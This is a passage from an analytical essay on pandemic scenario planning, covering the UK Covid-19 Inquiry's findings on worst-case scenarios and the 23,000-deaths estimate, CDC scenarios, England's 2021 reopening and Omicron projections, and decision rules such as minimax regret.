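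Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, argued that nobody can plan for everything and that her unit lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. Some witnesses went further and called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejects this because SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

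Planners could have prepared for a disease like COVID-19 without guessing which virus would cause it. Varying two properties, how easily a disease spreads and whether tracing can contain it, would have given them four scenarios, one of which would have looked much like COVID-19. Most of the US Hub's rounds also used four scenarios. The missing scenario is easier to name in hindsight, however, and experts across the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest threat.

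The assessments also left out the harm a response could do. Nobody had planned for a lockdown, so nobody had examined its side effects in advance. In April 2022, a UK-wide board on pandemic planning reported that the assessments still lacked a full analysis of such measures. It called this a significant gap, since lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

### The worst case in 2020

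On 28 February 2020, a Cabinet Office briefing set out the reasonable worst case for the new virus. In this scenario, according to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), one or several waves would infect about 80% of the population and kill up to 1% of those infected. In a country of 67 million people, that is up to about 540,000 deaths. The briefing added that other NHS patients might also die.

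The word "worst" made the scenario's infection figure sound less likely than it was. *Report 9* projected almost the same share of people infected if nobody changed their behaviour, so the extreme part of the scenario was the assumption that nobody would.

People misread the reasonable worst-case scenario as a forecast. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the UK's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, had already recorded unease about this risk in 2010. The influenza plans in effect treated the scenario as a forecast, because they took the number of people who would fall ill as fixed and covered only how to cope with them.

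The other misreading was to treat the scenario as remote. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* statement says that all four UK governments knew of the 80% figure but still failed to appreciate the danger, and it calls February 2020 "a lost month". The Doctor, the BMA's magazine, quotes the Inquiry's finding that Prime Minister Boris Johnson's lack of urgency came from "his optimism that it would amount to nothing". A rugby international went ahead at Twickenham on 7 March, as did the four-day Cheltenham horse-racing festival that followed. BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reports that, in a June message, Johnson asked why SAGE's scientists had not made their anxieties public at the time.

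The scenario gave no probability, which encouraged both misreadings. The likelihood test didn't help, since a danger with a 1 in 100,000 chance and one with an even chance would both pass it. Advisers could instead have told ministers the probability that the virus would spread widely in the UK and, separately, the share of people it would infect if it did and nobody acted. By late February that probability was rising quickly, and ministers could have seen it change from one briefing to the next.

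Actual outcomes can exceed a reasonable worst case. The UK Government's *Planning assumptions for the UK RWC scenario* (2020), dated 25 March, two days after the lockdown announcement, projected that 320,000 people would need hospital treatment by September and that 3,000 to 3,700 would die each week for about eight weeks. Its charts assumed poor compliance with the restrictions. In the week ending 17 April, registrars in England and Wales alone recorded 8,758 deaths with COVID-19 on the certificate, more than twice the top of the weekly range, so mortuaries sized from the 25 March figures would have run out of space. By then the government had a newer scenario, the Cabinet Office's *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 29 March 2020* (2020), which SPI-M-O and SAGE had endorsed.

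The same document warned that lifting the measures after six months would bring a second, larger peak later in the year. In May, SAGE agreed a new worst case. *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario* (2020) added two alternatives that differed in how fast the epidemic would grow as the government relaxed and reimposed measures, and broke the main scenario down by nation and by NHS region in England. These additions improved on a single national curve, although all three scenarios varied the same factor, the rate of growth.

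The warnings did not lead to a plan for leaving lockdown safely. The Doctor reports that the Inquiry found none of the four governments paid enough attention to the possibility of a second wave. Christina Pagel, a professor at University College London, quotes the testimony of John Edmunds, a modeller who advised SAGE: "We let this second wave happen." Edmunds said the government had understood the situation and known how to control it. If that is right, better scenarios alone would not have helped in the autumn, because nobody had decided in advance what to do if the scenario came true.

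### What the Inquiry recommended and what changed

In July 2024, Hallett recommended that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. She said their assessments should cover a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, include prevention, examine how emergencies combine, consider the effect on vulnerable people and take account of what the country can do. She also wanted less weight on likelihood, since planners can rarely estimate it well and unlikely events can still be disastrous.

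Her second report, in November 2025, made "anticipate multiple scenarios" the first of ten lessons. It notes that the next disease could be very different. COVID-19 killed between 0.5% and 1% of cases overall, whereas SARS killed about 10% and MERS about 35% at the start of their outbreaks. Children were at little risk from COVID-19 but may not be next time. The second lesson is to work out possible interventions in advance, match them to the scenarios and keep mandatory lockdown as a last resort. Governments should also have criteria for tightening and ending restrictions, and an exit plan.

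The report describes forecasts and models as tools for understanding the impact of decisions and says they "are not predictions". That is true of scenario projections, but a forecast is a prediction, and its users are entitled to judge it by its accuracy. A government that tells the public that no model output is a prediction gives up the most useful thing modellers can tell it about next week's hospital admissions, which is a forecast.

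The UK Government (2025) replied to the first report in January 2025. It agreed that planning should not rest on a single worst case, and said its guidance already required departments to generate several scenarios. It promised to state the assumptions behind each assessment more clearly and, by 2026, to test a method that ranks risks by how prepared the country is instead of how likely they are. The UK Health Security Agency was exploring health hazards under several sets of assumptions, including some in which countermeasures work. The government rejected a single UK-wide emergency strategy as unwieldy and poorly suited to devolution.

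The government kept the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for general capabilities useful in many emergencies. This makes sense for what every severe pandemic requires, such as hospital staff and protective equipment. It works badly for capabilities that depend on the disease, because the scenario with the most deaths doesn't place the greatest demand on every service. An influenza pandemic that killed 820,000 people would overwhelm mortuaries but give contact tracers little useful work, while a slower virus that killed a quarter as many could require a tracing system many times larger.

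The UK Government (2026) responded to the second report on 25 March 2026 and published a new Pandemic Preparedness Strategy the same day. By then, officials had drafted an operating plan for a pandemic, under which a central taskforce would take over from the emergency committee COBR if the crisis lasted. They had also updated the pandemic entry in the national risk assessment in 2025, with fuller assumptions about vulnerable groups. In September and October 2025, the government ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise, which tested parts of the taskforce.

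Most of these changes concern who makes decisions and how they communicate. Progress was slower on the central gap of 2020, which was what to do short of a lockdown. The new strategy commits the health department to reviewing the evidence on community protection measures and developing policy options that allow for their side effects. In March 2026, six years after the first lockdown, the department had not yet developed those options.

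### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that a mandatory lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. This number, the Inquiry's most quoted, is a projection for a scenario that didn't happen. The full report, in a passage that the World Socialist Web Site (2025) quotes, says that "modelling has established" a reduction of 48%.

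GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* traces the figure to Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, which compared a lockdown on 16 March with the real one on 23 March. It closely matches a 2021 estimate by Knock, Whittles and colleagues, also at Imperial, in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*. In their model, locking down a week earlier cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). The number of deaths avoided could therefore range from about 10,000 to 33,000, even if the structure of the model is right.

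For a calculation like this, researchers fit a model to the real epidemic, then rerun it with the lockdown seven days earlier. They have to assume that people would have obeyed an order on 16 March as fully as they did a week later, after seven more days of alarming news. They also have to separate the effect of the order from changes that people were already making, although both happened within days of each other.

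Simple arithmetic shows that the estimated 48% reduction is not excessive. If infections had been doubling every three and a half days right up to the lockdown, acting a week earlier would have cut them by 75%. A 48% reduction corresponds to roughly one doubling in that week, which fits an epidemic that was already slowing after the government advised people on 16 March to isolate and keep their distance.

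Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. UnHerd (2025) complained that the Inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed research on lockdowns' effect on mortality. The statistician Simon Wood raised a more specific challenge. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021), he worked backwards from daily deaths and concluded that infections were probably falling before the lockdown began. If so, voluntary changes in behaviour caused much of the fall, and locking down earlier would have saved fewer lives than the model's results imply.

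The Observer's *Unmasked* (2025) defended the Inquiry's finding of 23,000 avoidable deaths. It conceded that the exact number is unknowable, but argued that different methods would still give thousands. That seems the fairest reading, because any measure that works saves more lives if it starts sooner while infections are growing, and Wood's analysis does not contradict this. But modelling can't "establish" a figure of 23,000. The Inquiry's finding would have been easier to defend if it had given a range and named the model.

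The Inquiry also says that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. This is hard to reconcile with the 23,000 figure, because the first claim depends on advice being enough and the second on the lockdown order being needed. Knock and colleagues found that, of the measures England used, only national lockdown consistently brought R below 1, which suggests that advice alone would not have been enough. Wood's result suggests instead that advice was enough and the lockdown order mattered less. Even if advice alone was not enough, giving it earlier could still have slowed the epidemic while the government built up testing.

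The estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths only runs to 1 July, and the epidemic continued after that. At a fatality rate of 1%, 23,000 fewer deaths means about 2.3 million fewer infections, or 4% of England's population. Those people would still have been susceptible in the autumn, which would have made R about 4% higher. Starting from the same number of infections, that would lead to about 40% more new infections after eight generations if nobody reacted. The number of lives saved over the whole pandemic could therefore have been smaller than 23,000, or larger if the government had used the extra time well.

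### The CDC's planning scenarios and season outlooks

On 20 May 2020 the US CDC published five planning scenarios for federal modellers and public health officials. Four used low or high values for transmission and severity, with R at 2 or 3 and a fatality rate of 0.2% or 1% among people with symptoms. The fifth was a "current best estimate", with an R of 2.5, a fatality rate of 0.4% among people with symptoms, and 35% of infections causing no symptoms. The CDC said the scenarios were not predictions.

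Readers concentrated on the fifth scenario, which assumed that 65% of infected people had symptoms and that 0.4% of those with symptoms died. Together these figures imply a death rate of 0.26% of all infections, which some commentators cited as official proof that COVID-19 was not much worse than influenza. The biologist Carl Bergstrom and other critics objected that the fatality rates were far too low.

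New York City's figures support the critics. By late May the city had counted about 21,000 confirmed and probable deaths among 8.4 million residents. If 0.26% of infected people died, that many deaths would have required about 8 million infections, or 96% of the city. Antibody tests suggested that about 20% of residents had been infected, which implies a death rate of more than 1% among infected people.

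In July, the CDC revised its best estimate of the fatality rate to 0.65% of all infections, and in September it replaced that figure with separate rates by age, from 0.003% for people under 20 to 5.4% for those aged 70 and over. Calling one scenario the best estimate encouraged people to read it as a forecast, but it also gave critics a number they could test, and the agency corrected it within two months. The British worst case was harder to prove wrong because any outcome below it was consistent with it. Planners need both kinds of scenario, and the May 2020 set would have served them better if its high case had been more severe, since outcomes at a New York hospital had already been worse than the CDC's upper bound.

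Since 2023 the CDC has also published an outlook before each respiratory season. It uses scenario projections, past seasons and expert judgement to compare the expected combined hospital burden of COVID-19, influenza and RSV with that of the previous season. For 2023–24 the agency expected a similar number of admissions to the year before. It expected a similar or lower combined peak for 2024–25 and a similar combined peak for 2025–26.

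A hospital manager can understand and use these outlooks without knowing anything about models. But "similar" has no stated range, so it is hard to tell when an outlook was wrong. The word also doesn't show how widely the projections for 2023–24 varied.

Combining three viruses into one peak also hides changes that matter to a hospital. The winter of 2024–25 brought the first high-severity influenza season in the US since 2017–18, while COVID-19 was milder than the year before. A hospital that looked only at the combined peak would have had little warning to stock more influenza antivirals. Agencies could give a range and its probability for each virus on the same page, and these forecasts could be scored the following spring.

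## Using scenarios to choose a policy

A hospital can prepare for a bad winter without estimating how likely one is, but ministers deciding whether to reopen shops or close them again have to compare what each policy would do in several possible futures. England's government faced that choice repeatedly in 2021, first as it lifted the third national lockdown and then when Omicron arrived, and modellers supplied projections each time.

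### Reopening in steps

The government published its roadmap out of lockdown on 22 February 2021. The earliest dates for reopening were 8 March for schools, 12 April for shops and outdoor hospitality, and 17 May for indoor hospitality. The last legal limits on social contact would end no earlier than 21 June. Before each step, ministers would check that vaccination was on schedule, that vaccines were keeping people out of hospital, that infections did not threaten to overwhelm the NHS, and that no new variant had changed the assessment.

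In January SPI-M-O had asked modellers to project several speeds of reopening, from "very fast" to "gradual". Ferguson (2023) recalls in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that Imperial's team suggested gradual steps, spaced far enough apart to measure the effect of each. He adds that the roadmap put reopening ahead of keeping deaths to an absolute minimum, a choice he thought was for politicians to make.

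Groups at Warwick, Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) contributed projections to most of the six rounds of documents that followed between February and October. Keeling and colleagues, who ran the Warwick model, report that the last data arrived on a Monday or Tuesday, SPI-M-O met on Wednesday and SAGE met on Thursday. Ministers announced their decision the next Monday, and it took effect a week later, about 13 days after the latest data. In June 2021, when reported cases were doubling roughly every 10 days, they would have more than doubled in that time.

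The projections had to show whether the next step would push hospital admissions in England back towards the peaks of the first two waves (3,099 and 4,134 a day), which is easier than projecting the number of admissions accurately. In every round except June's, the Warwick group broadly concluded that it would not. Admissions stayed between 500 and 1,000 a day from mid-July until Omicron, so the group was right about every step the government took.

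### How the errors cancelled

Keeling and colleagues compared the Warwick projections from each round with what happened next:

| Round | Main errors in the assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | No Delta; vaccination too fast; vaccine protection too low; people too quick to return to normal | Later admissions well inside the 95% interval; deaths too high |
| 29 March | No Delta; people too quick to return to normal | Central projection close to admissions until the late July peak |
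| 4 May | The same | Admissions too low from late May |
| 8 June | Delta included; vaccine protection too low; people too quick to return to normal | Admissions too high in the main runs |
| 6 July | No football surge or isolation alerts | Admissions mostly inside the combined range of seven scenarios |
| 12 October | Caution slightly misjudged; no Omicron | Missed both the October rise and the Omicron wave |

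The February and March projections did well partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. People returned to normal more slowly than the group's one-step changes assumed, which pushed the projections too high. Delta then raised R by an estimated 67% (range 44% to 95%), which pushed them too low. For example, if a model sets risky contact at 100 when it is really 60, and leaves out a variant that spreads 1.67 times as easily, its R is almost exactly right, because 60 × 1.67 is about 100.

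The June round shows that two opposite errors had been cancelling each other out. By then the group had corrected one by adding Delta, but it still expected people to mix freely as soon as the law allowed. As a result, the main projections overshot and were worse than before.

As in the booster example, a model can get the total right and still misestimate the effect of a policy. A minister who used the March model to estimate what would happen if people dropped all their remaining caution would have got the wrong answer, because the model already assumed they would drop most of it.

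When R was close to 1, even small errors determined whether projected admissions stayed flat or grew exponentially. Small errors in estimates of vaccine protection mattered just as much. Keeling and colleagues point out that raising effectiveness against death from 98% to 99% halves deaths among vaccinated people.

They judged their own projections a useful policy tool, but they made the comparison by eye, without scores. In several rounds they also concentrated on the assumptions that later turned out to be closest to reality. The July result is also weak evidence because the actual outcome is likely to fall inside a band that combines seven 95% intervals.

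### Four more weeks

The government postponed the last step from 21 June to 19 July because of Delta. Panovska-Griffiths, Swallow and colleagues (2022) ran one of the models behind the advice on that decision. Their paper, *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants*, reports that between 23 May and 17 June daily cases rose from 1,734 to 9,371 and daily admissions from 114 to 242. Admissions were still 6% of their January peak, so under a rule based on the number of admissions, the step would have gone ahead. The case for waiting rested on the growth in cases and admissions and on the new variant.

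*Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England* (Sonabend, Whittles et al., 2021) used Imperial's model to estimate the effect of delaying reopening from 21 June to 19 July. In the model's central estimates, hospital admissions might have peaked at 3,900 a day (95% range 1,500 to 5,700) with the earlier date and 1,400 a day (700 to 1,700) with the later one. Actual admissions stayed below 1,400 a day. If the model overestimated both peaks for the same reason, the threefold ratio between them could still be about right, but the delay would have prevented fewer admissions than estimated.

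The delay also gave modellers time to learn more about vaccine protection. In June the Warwick group assumed that two AstraZeneca doses cut the risk of hospital admission with Delta by 86%, 90% or 95%. The remaining risk therefore ranged from 5% to 14%, nearly a threefold difference. By July the group was using 94%. The Warwick document had listed this learning as one of three benefits of waiting, along with more vaccination before the peak and a chance to separate Delta's effect from that of the May reopening. Over the four weeks of the delay, the share of adults with two doses rose from 60% to 68%.

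Waiting made sense in June because its downsides were fairly small and the most important unknown was about to become clearer. Both conditions are worth checking whenever a government considers delaying a decision.

### Omicron: what ministers saw

On 8 December 2021 the government announced Plan B, a package of milder measures such as masks and working from home. A week later, Omicron infections were doubling about every two days. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) set out scenarios for England under Plan B and under two tighter sets of rules, equivalent to earlier steps of the roadmap.

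| Measures | Peak hospital admissions a day | Peak deaths a day |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 6,000 |
| Like Step 2: shops open, hospitality only outdoors | 3,000 to 7,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Like Step 1: most non-essential businesses closed | 1,500 to 5,000 while in force | 200 to 2,000 while in force |

The ranges overlap so much that the table can't show how many admissions a tighter policy would prevent. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the virus, and the rows don't compare policies under the same assumptions, because the figures combine results from different models. SPI-M-O attached its usual warning that the scenarios were not forecasts, but a government briefing that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later published said that staying with Plan B "would mean" those peaks, although it listed severity among the uncertainties.

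The same statement also contained a real forecast, that admissions were "highly likely" (80% to 90% in SPI-M-O's vocabulary) to reach 1,000 to 2,000 a day by the end of the year. They reached roughly 2,000, the top of that range.

Nobody knew how severe Omicron was. The SPI-M-O chairs' *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of severity. Intrinsic severity is how Omicron compares with Delta in people of the same age, vaccination status and infection history. Realised severity is how the two compare in the people each variant actually infects. A variant that reinfects many people who have some immunity can look mild even if it is intrinsically as severe as the last one.

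LSHTM's modellers set Omicron's intrinsic severity equal to Delta's, while Warwick's modelled it at 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of Delta's. Even at 20%, Warwick projected a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 hospital admissions a day without further measures. The chairs concluded that the possible outcomes "cannot be given prior probabilities" and that ministers would have to decide before the uncertainty was resolved.

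The scenarios also supported acting early, but gave reason to doubt how much action would achieve. A short, early intervention would give officials time to see whether it was enough. *SAGE 99 Minute*, the record of SAGE's 16 December meeting, expresses high confidence that earlier measures have a greater effect. But in the models, a short, sharp intervention cut total admissions by only a little over 10%. It mostly delayed admissions, which lowers the peak and gives boosters time to work.

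### What ministers did and what followed

The cabinet met on 20 December and rejected further restrictions. Nelson and Andrews report in *Sage memo makes the case for lockdown* that the prime minister said he would revisit the decision. Plan B ended on 27 January 2022 and all legal restrictions ended on 24 February, according to *Modelling the medium-term dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 transmission in England* (Barnard, Davies and colleagues, 2022).

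Admissions peaked at roughly 2,000 a day around the new year, below the scenario minimum of 3,000. The Spectator journalist Michael Simmons pointed out that deaths peaked at 273 on 21 January. That was less than half the scenario minimum for deaths.

Milder disease explains part of the gap. Ferguson writes that Imperial's first analysis, on 23 December, found that the risk of hospitalisation was about 40% lower with Omicron than with Delta. A larger analysis in early 2022 put the risk of admission 59% lower and the risk of death 69% lower. Imperial's scenarios had assumed equal severity, and most of those that matched Omicron's growth projected at least 28,000 extra deaths by June 2022. Ferguson had told officials that they could scale this figure in proportion to severity, and a 69% reduction would bring it to about 8,700.

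Severity can't be the whole explanation, though. The later estimate of Omicron's admission risk, 41% of Delta's, lies between two of the levels Warwick ran, and Warwick's projections were too high even at the lower one. Both groups assumed that people would not become more careful on their own, but Keeling and colleagues later found that people became much more careful over Christmas. Warwick also assumed that Omicron was two to four times as transmissible as Delta, while LSHTM's latest runs used only 1.4 to 2.05 times. The record doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

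Even without new restrictions, England had Plan B in force and a booster campaign running at full speed. Barnard and colleagues estimate that without boosters England would have had 23,400 more deaths and 108,000 more admissions between October 2021 and December 2022.

The good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was good. On 20 December ministers had no reliable estimate of severity, and with infections doubling every two days, each day's delay would have raised infections by about 40%. They had some luck in how soon the evidence arrived. SPI-M-O had expected it to take four to six weeks to learn whether Omicron was milder, but a South African study appeared on 21 December and Imperial's two days later. On 22 December SPI-M-O (2021) still considered precise estimates extremely difficult, because many earlier infections had never led to a positive test, but even a rough estimate was much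 better than none.

### Were the milder scenarios left out?

The argument began on Twitter the weekend before the cabinet met. In *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, Nelson, the editor of The Spectator, reported the bank JP Morgan's observation about LSHTM's study, which assumed throughout that Omicron was as severe as Delta. He asked Graham Medley, SPI-M-O's chair and an LSHTM professor, why there was no milder scenario. City A.M.'s *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating Omicron is milder than Delta variant* quotes Medley's answer that "decision-makers are only interested in scenarios where decisions have to be made". Medley added that modellers "model what we are asked to model".

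Critics took this as an admission that officials had ordered gloomy scenarios to justify a lockdown. When Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, defended the breadth of SAGE's advice in the Times, Nelson asked in *What Patrick Vallance doesn’t say about Sage* who had requested the scenarios.

Medley and other SPI-M members replied in a joint article that the worst case gets the most attention but is only one of many futures the groups consider, and that ministers also weigh costs the models leave out. In a fast-moving epidemic, policymakers would rather have uncertain results now than precise ones too late to act on. South Africa's population is much younger than Britain's, which is a scientific reason not to rely on the South African reports, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new SPI-M-O consensus statement on COVID-19* (2021).

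In *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, the Institute for Government sided mostly with the modellers. It described the published projections as a wide range, not a worst case, but thought that Medley's tweets could easily be misunderstood.

Both sides were partly right. The modellers considered milder versions of Omicron as well as severe ones. Warwick's runs included Omicron at 10%, 20% and 50% of Delta's severity, and SPI-M-O's summary table used the 20% and 50% runs. SPI-M-O had also explained in an earlier December statement that a small wave would require little immune escape and very high protection. But the 10% runs did not set the bottom of the published range, neither modelling group accounted for people becoming more careful, and nobody said how plausible a small wave was. A minister who read only the table would have thought that 3,000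 admissions a day was the best possible outcome under Plan B.

Medley's principle that only scenarios needing a decision are worth modelling is also a poor guide to decisions. Restrictions turn out to be unnecessary in a mild scenario, so leaving that scenario out hides their main drawback. A year later he told Nelson, in *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas*, that the modellers had made sure the people they briefed understood. That may be true, but the public had only the documents.

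### Regret

When nobody can agree on probabilities, one option is to compare policies by how badly each could turn out to have been the wrong choice. Suppose a new variant may be mild or severe, and officials put the combined cost of illness and restrictions on one scale:

| Policy | Cost if mild | Cost if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Wait for a trigger | 15 | 70 | 20 |
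| Do nothing | 0 | 200 | 150 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the loss of the best policy in the same future. If the variant is mild, doing nothing is best, with a loss of 0, so restricting now has a regret of 40 and waiting for a trigger has a regret of 15. If the variant is severe, restricting now is best, with a loss of 50, so waiting for a trigger has a regret of 20 and doing nothing has a regret of 150. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is waiting for a trigger.

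A more cautious rule would pick the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, which is restricting now, at 50. It differs from the regret rule because it uses only the severe column, and so leaves out the harm of unnecessary restrictions.

If modellers drop the mild scenario, only the severe column of the table is left. Restricting now then costs 50 against 70 for the trigger, so it is the better option under every rule. Ministers would reach a different decision because of which scenarios the modellers chose to run.

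### Testing California's rules in 20,000 futures

In robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed, analysts list the candidate policies and simulate each one in thousands of futures, each based on different assumptions. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of those futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021), in *Reopening California*, applied the method to rules for tightening and loosening restrictions. RAND's *Reopening Under Uncertainty* notes that many US states tied reopening to case counts, the share of positive tests or hospital capacity. California's plan let a county leave the strictest tier only when it had fewer than seven new cases a day per 100,000 people and fewer than 8% of tests were positive.

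The simulated rules set restrictions on a scale from level 1 (none) to level 6 (a stay-at-home order for everyone but essential workers). The level was 1 plus a "caution" number multiplied by the number of infected people per thousand, capped at 6. With one person in a thousand infected, a caution of 2 gives level 3 and a caution of 5 gives level 6. If an infection lasts 14 days, seven new cases a day per 100,000 means that about one person in a thousand is infected, so California's rule corresponded to a caution of about 5.

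The study compared 78 rules, which either kept caution constant, cut it on a set date, or reduced it smoothly as vaccination rose. The researchers fitted their model to California's deaths up to December 2020 and kept 100 sets of parameters that matched. They combined each set with 200 combinations of values for factors that were still uncertain: how well vaccines prevented transmission, how fast and how widely people took them, how behaviour changed after vaccination, how long immunity lasted and how transmissible the virus became. This gave 20,000 possible futures, and testing every rule in each one took 1.56 million runs.

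They calculated regret separately for deaths and for days under restrictions, and judged each rule by its 75th-percentile regret. In the table, a 12 for deaths means that in three-quarters of the futures, the rule led to at most 12 more deaths per 100,000 than the best rule for that future.

| Caution | Regret in deaths per 100,000 | Regret in days of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 throughout | 0 | 252 |
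| 12, cut to 6 on 4 July 2021 | 6 | 240 |
| 24, cut to 2.4 on 4 July 2021 | 9 | 213 |
| 6 throughout, the baseline | 12 | 238 |
| 6, cut to 3 on 10 March 2021 | 24 | 211 |
| 0.5 throughout | 93 | 73 |

Starting at 24 and relaxing sharply in July led to 3 fewer deaths per 100,000 than the baseline, or about 1,200 fewer in a state the size of California, and 25 fewer days of restrictions. Economists would say that this policy dominates the baseline, because it does better on both measures. All the constant rules except the strictest and the loosest were dominated in this way. Relaxing the baseline early did not improve both outcomes. Halving its caution in March saved 27 days of restrictions but doubled the regret in deaths.

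California vaccinated its most vulnerable residents first, so the average infection became less deadly, and the same number of cases justified less restriction in July than in January. This finding is useful because it doesn't depend on how many days of restrictions a life is worth. The state had moved in the same direction by March 2021, when it tied its thresholds to vaccination.

In the model, people did not respond to rising infections unless the government made them. The English record suggests this is the study's most important gap, since voluntary caution changed the course of the epidemic there at least twice in 2021. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues acknowledge that such responses might even dominate the results. They also generated all 20,000 futures from one model, varying its inputs but not its structure. The number of days under restrictions is a crude measure of burden too,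 since it counts a day at level 2 the same as a day at level 6.

### Triggers that fire in time

The trigger did well in the cost table because officials imposed restrictions only if the variant proved severe. That advantage depends on the signal coming early enough. If late data raised the trigger's cost in the severe future from 70 to 95, its maximum regret would be 45, and restricting now would have the lowest maximum regret, at 40.

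How early officials need to act depends on how fast admissions are growing. Suppose hospitals can cope with 3,000 admissions a day, and new restrictions take 10 days to affect admissions. If admissions double every 10 days, officials can wait until there are 1,500 a day. If admissions double every two days, as Omicron infections did, they will double five times before the restrictions work, so officials have to act at about 94 a day. If reporting delays add two more days, officials have to act when reported admissions reach about 47 a day.

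England already had 500 to 1,000 admissions a day from Delta in December 2021, so a threshold of 94 would have been useful only if Omicron patients were counted separately. On 15 December, SPI-M-O warned that measures introduced after a noticeable rise in admissions would very likely come too late to lower the peak much. It also expected the Christmas holidays to disrupt the data at the worst time.

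A better trigger uses the growth rate or the share of a new variant, because these change before hospital admissions do. One common PCR test gave a distinctive partial result for Alpha and Omicron, which revealed the variant days before laboratories could sequence it. Ferguson criticised the UK's COVID-19 alert levels of May 2020 for relying on the number of cases rather than their growth, which risked delaying tighter rules until infections were already very high. But growth rates are noisy when numbers are small, and a trigger that fires too easily leads to needless restrictions. Requiring fast growth in two separate data sources is a reasonable compromise.

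Publishing a trigger in advance also spares ministers from arguing about the principle during a wave. But a threshold chosen for one variant can be wrong for the next. The California results support publishing the rule along with the conditions that will change it, such as a vaccination level.

### When rough probabilities are better

A policy's largest regret depends on which futures are listed, so whoever writes the list can steer the decision. Suppose the cost table included a third future, a very severe variant in which restricting now costs 60, waiting for the trigger costs 150 and doing nothing costs 400. The trigger's largest regret would rise from 20 to 90, and minimax regret would favour restricting now, whose largest regret is 40. This would be true even if everyone thought the third future had a one-in-a-thousand chance, because minimax regret ignores likelihood.

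Using a percentile, as the California study did, reduces this problem but implicitly assigns probabilities, because a 75th percentile treats each simulated future as equally likely. If the researchers had sampled twice as many futures with a highly transmissible virus, the 75th-percentile regrets would have changed. They report that using a different percentile changed the ranking of the rules, but constant rules were still dominated.

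The alternative is to state rough probabilities openly. If the variant has probability p of being severe, the expected costs in the original table are 40 + 10p for restricting now, 15 + 55p for the trigger and 200p for doing nothing. The trigger has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 10% and 56%. Doing nothing has the lowest below that range, and restricting now has the lowest above it.

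Expected cost also handles the third future better, because it weights an unlikely disaster by its probability. If the chances are 69% mild, 30% severe and 1% very severe, the expected cost is about 43 for restricting now, 33 for the trigger and 64 for doing nothing.

SPI-M-O's chairs had a serious reason for refusing to give probabilities in December 2021, because nobody had a track record of predicting a new variant's severity. But choosing a policy still implies a judgement about probability. If the only options are doing nothing and restricting now, doing nothing makes sense in this table only if the chance of a severe variant is below about 21%, so a cabinet that did nothing would be implicitly betting that the chance was lower than that.

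As with the Round 9 vaccine decision, experts need only judge whether the true probability is above or below the break-even point, and even disagreement about that may hardly matter. Estimates from 40% to 70% fall on both sides of the 56% break-even point, but within that range, choosing wrongly between the trigger and restricting now raises the expected loss by at most 7. The expected loss from doing nothing would be at least 36 higher than from either option.
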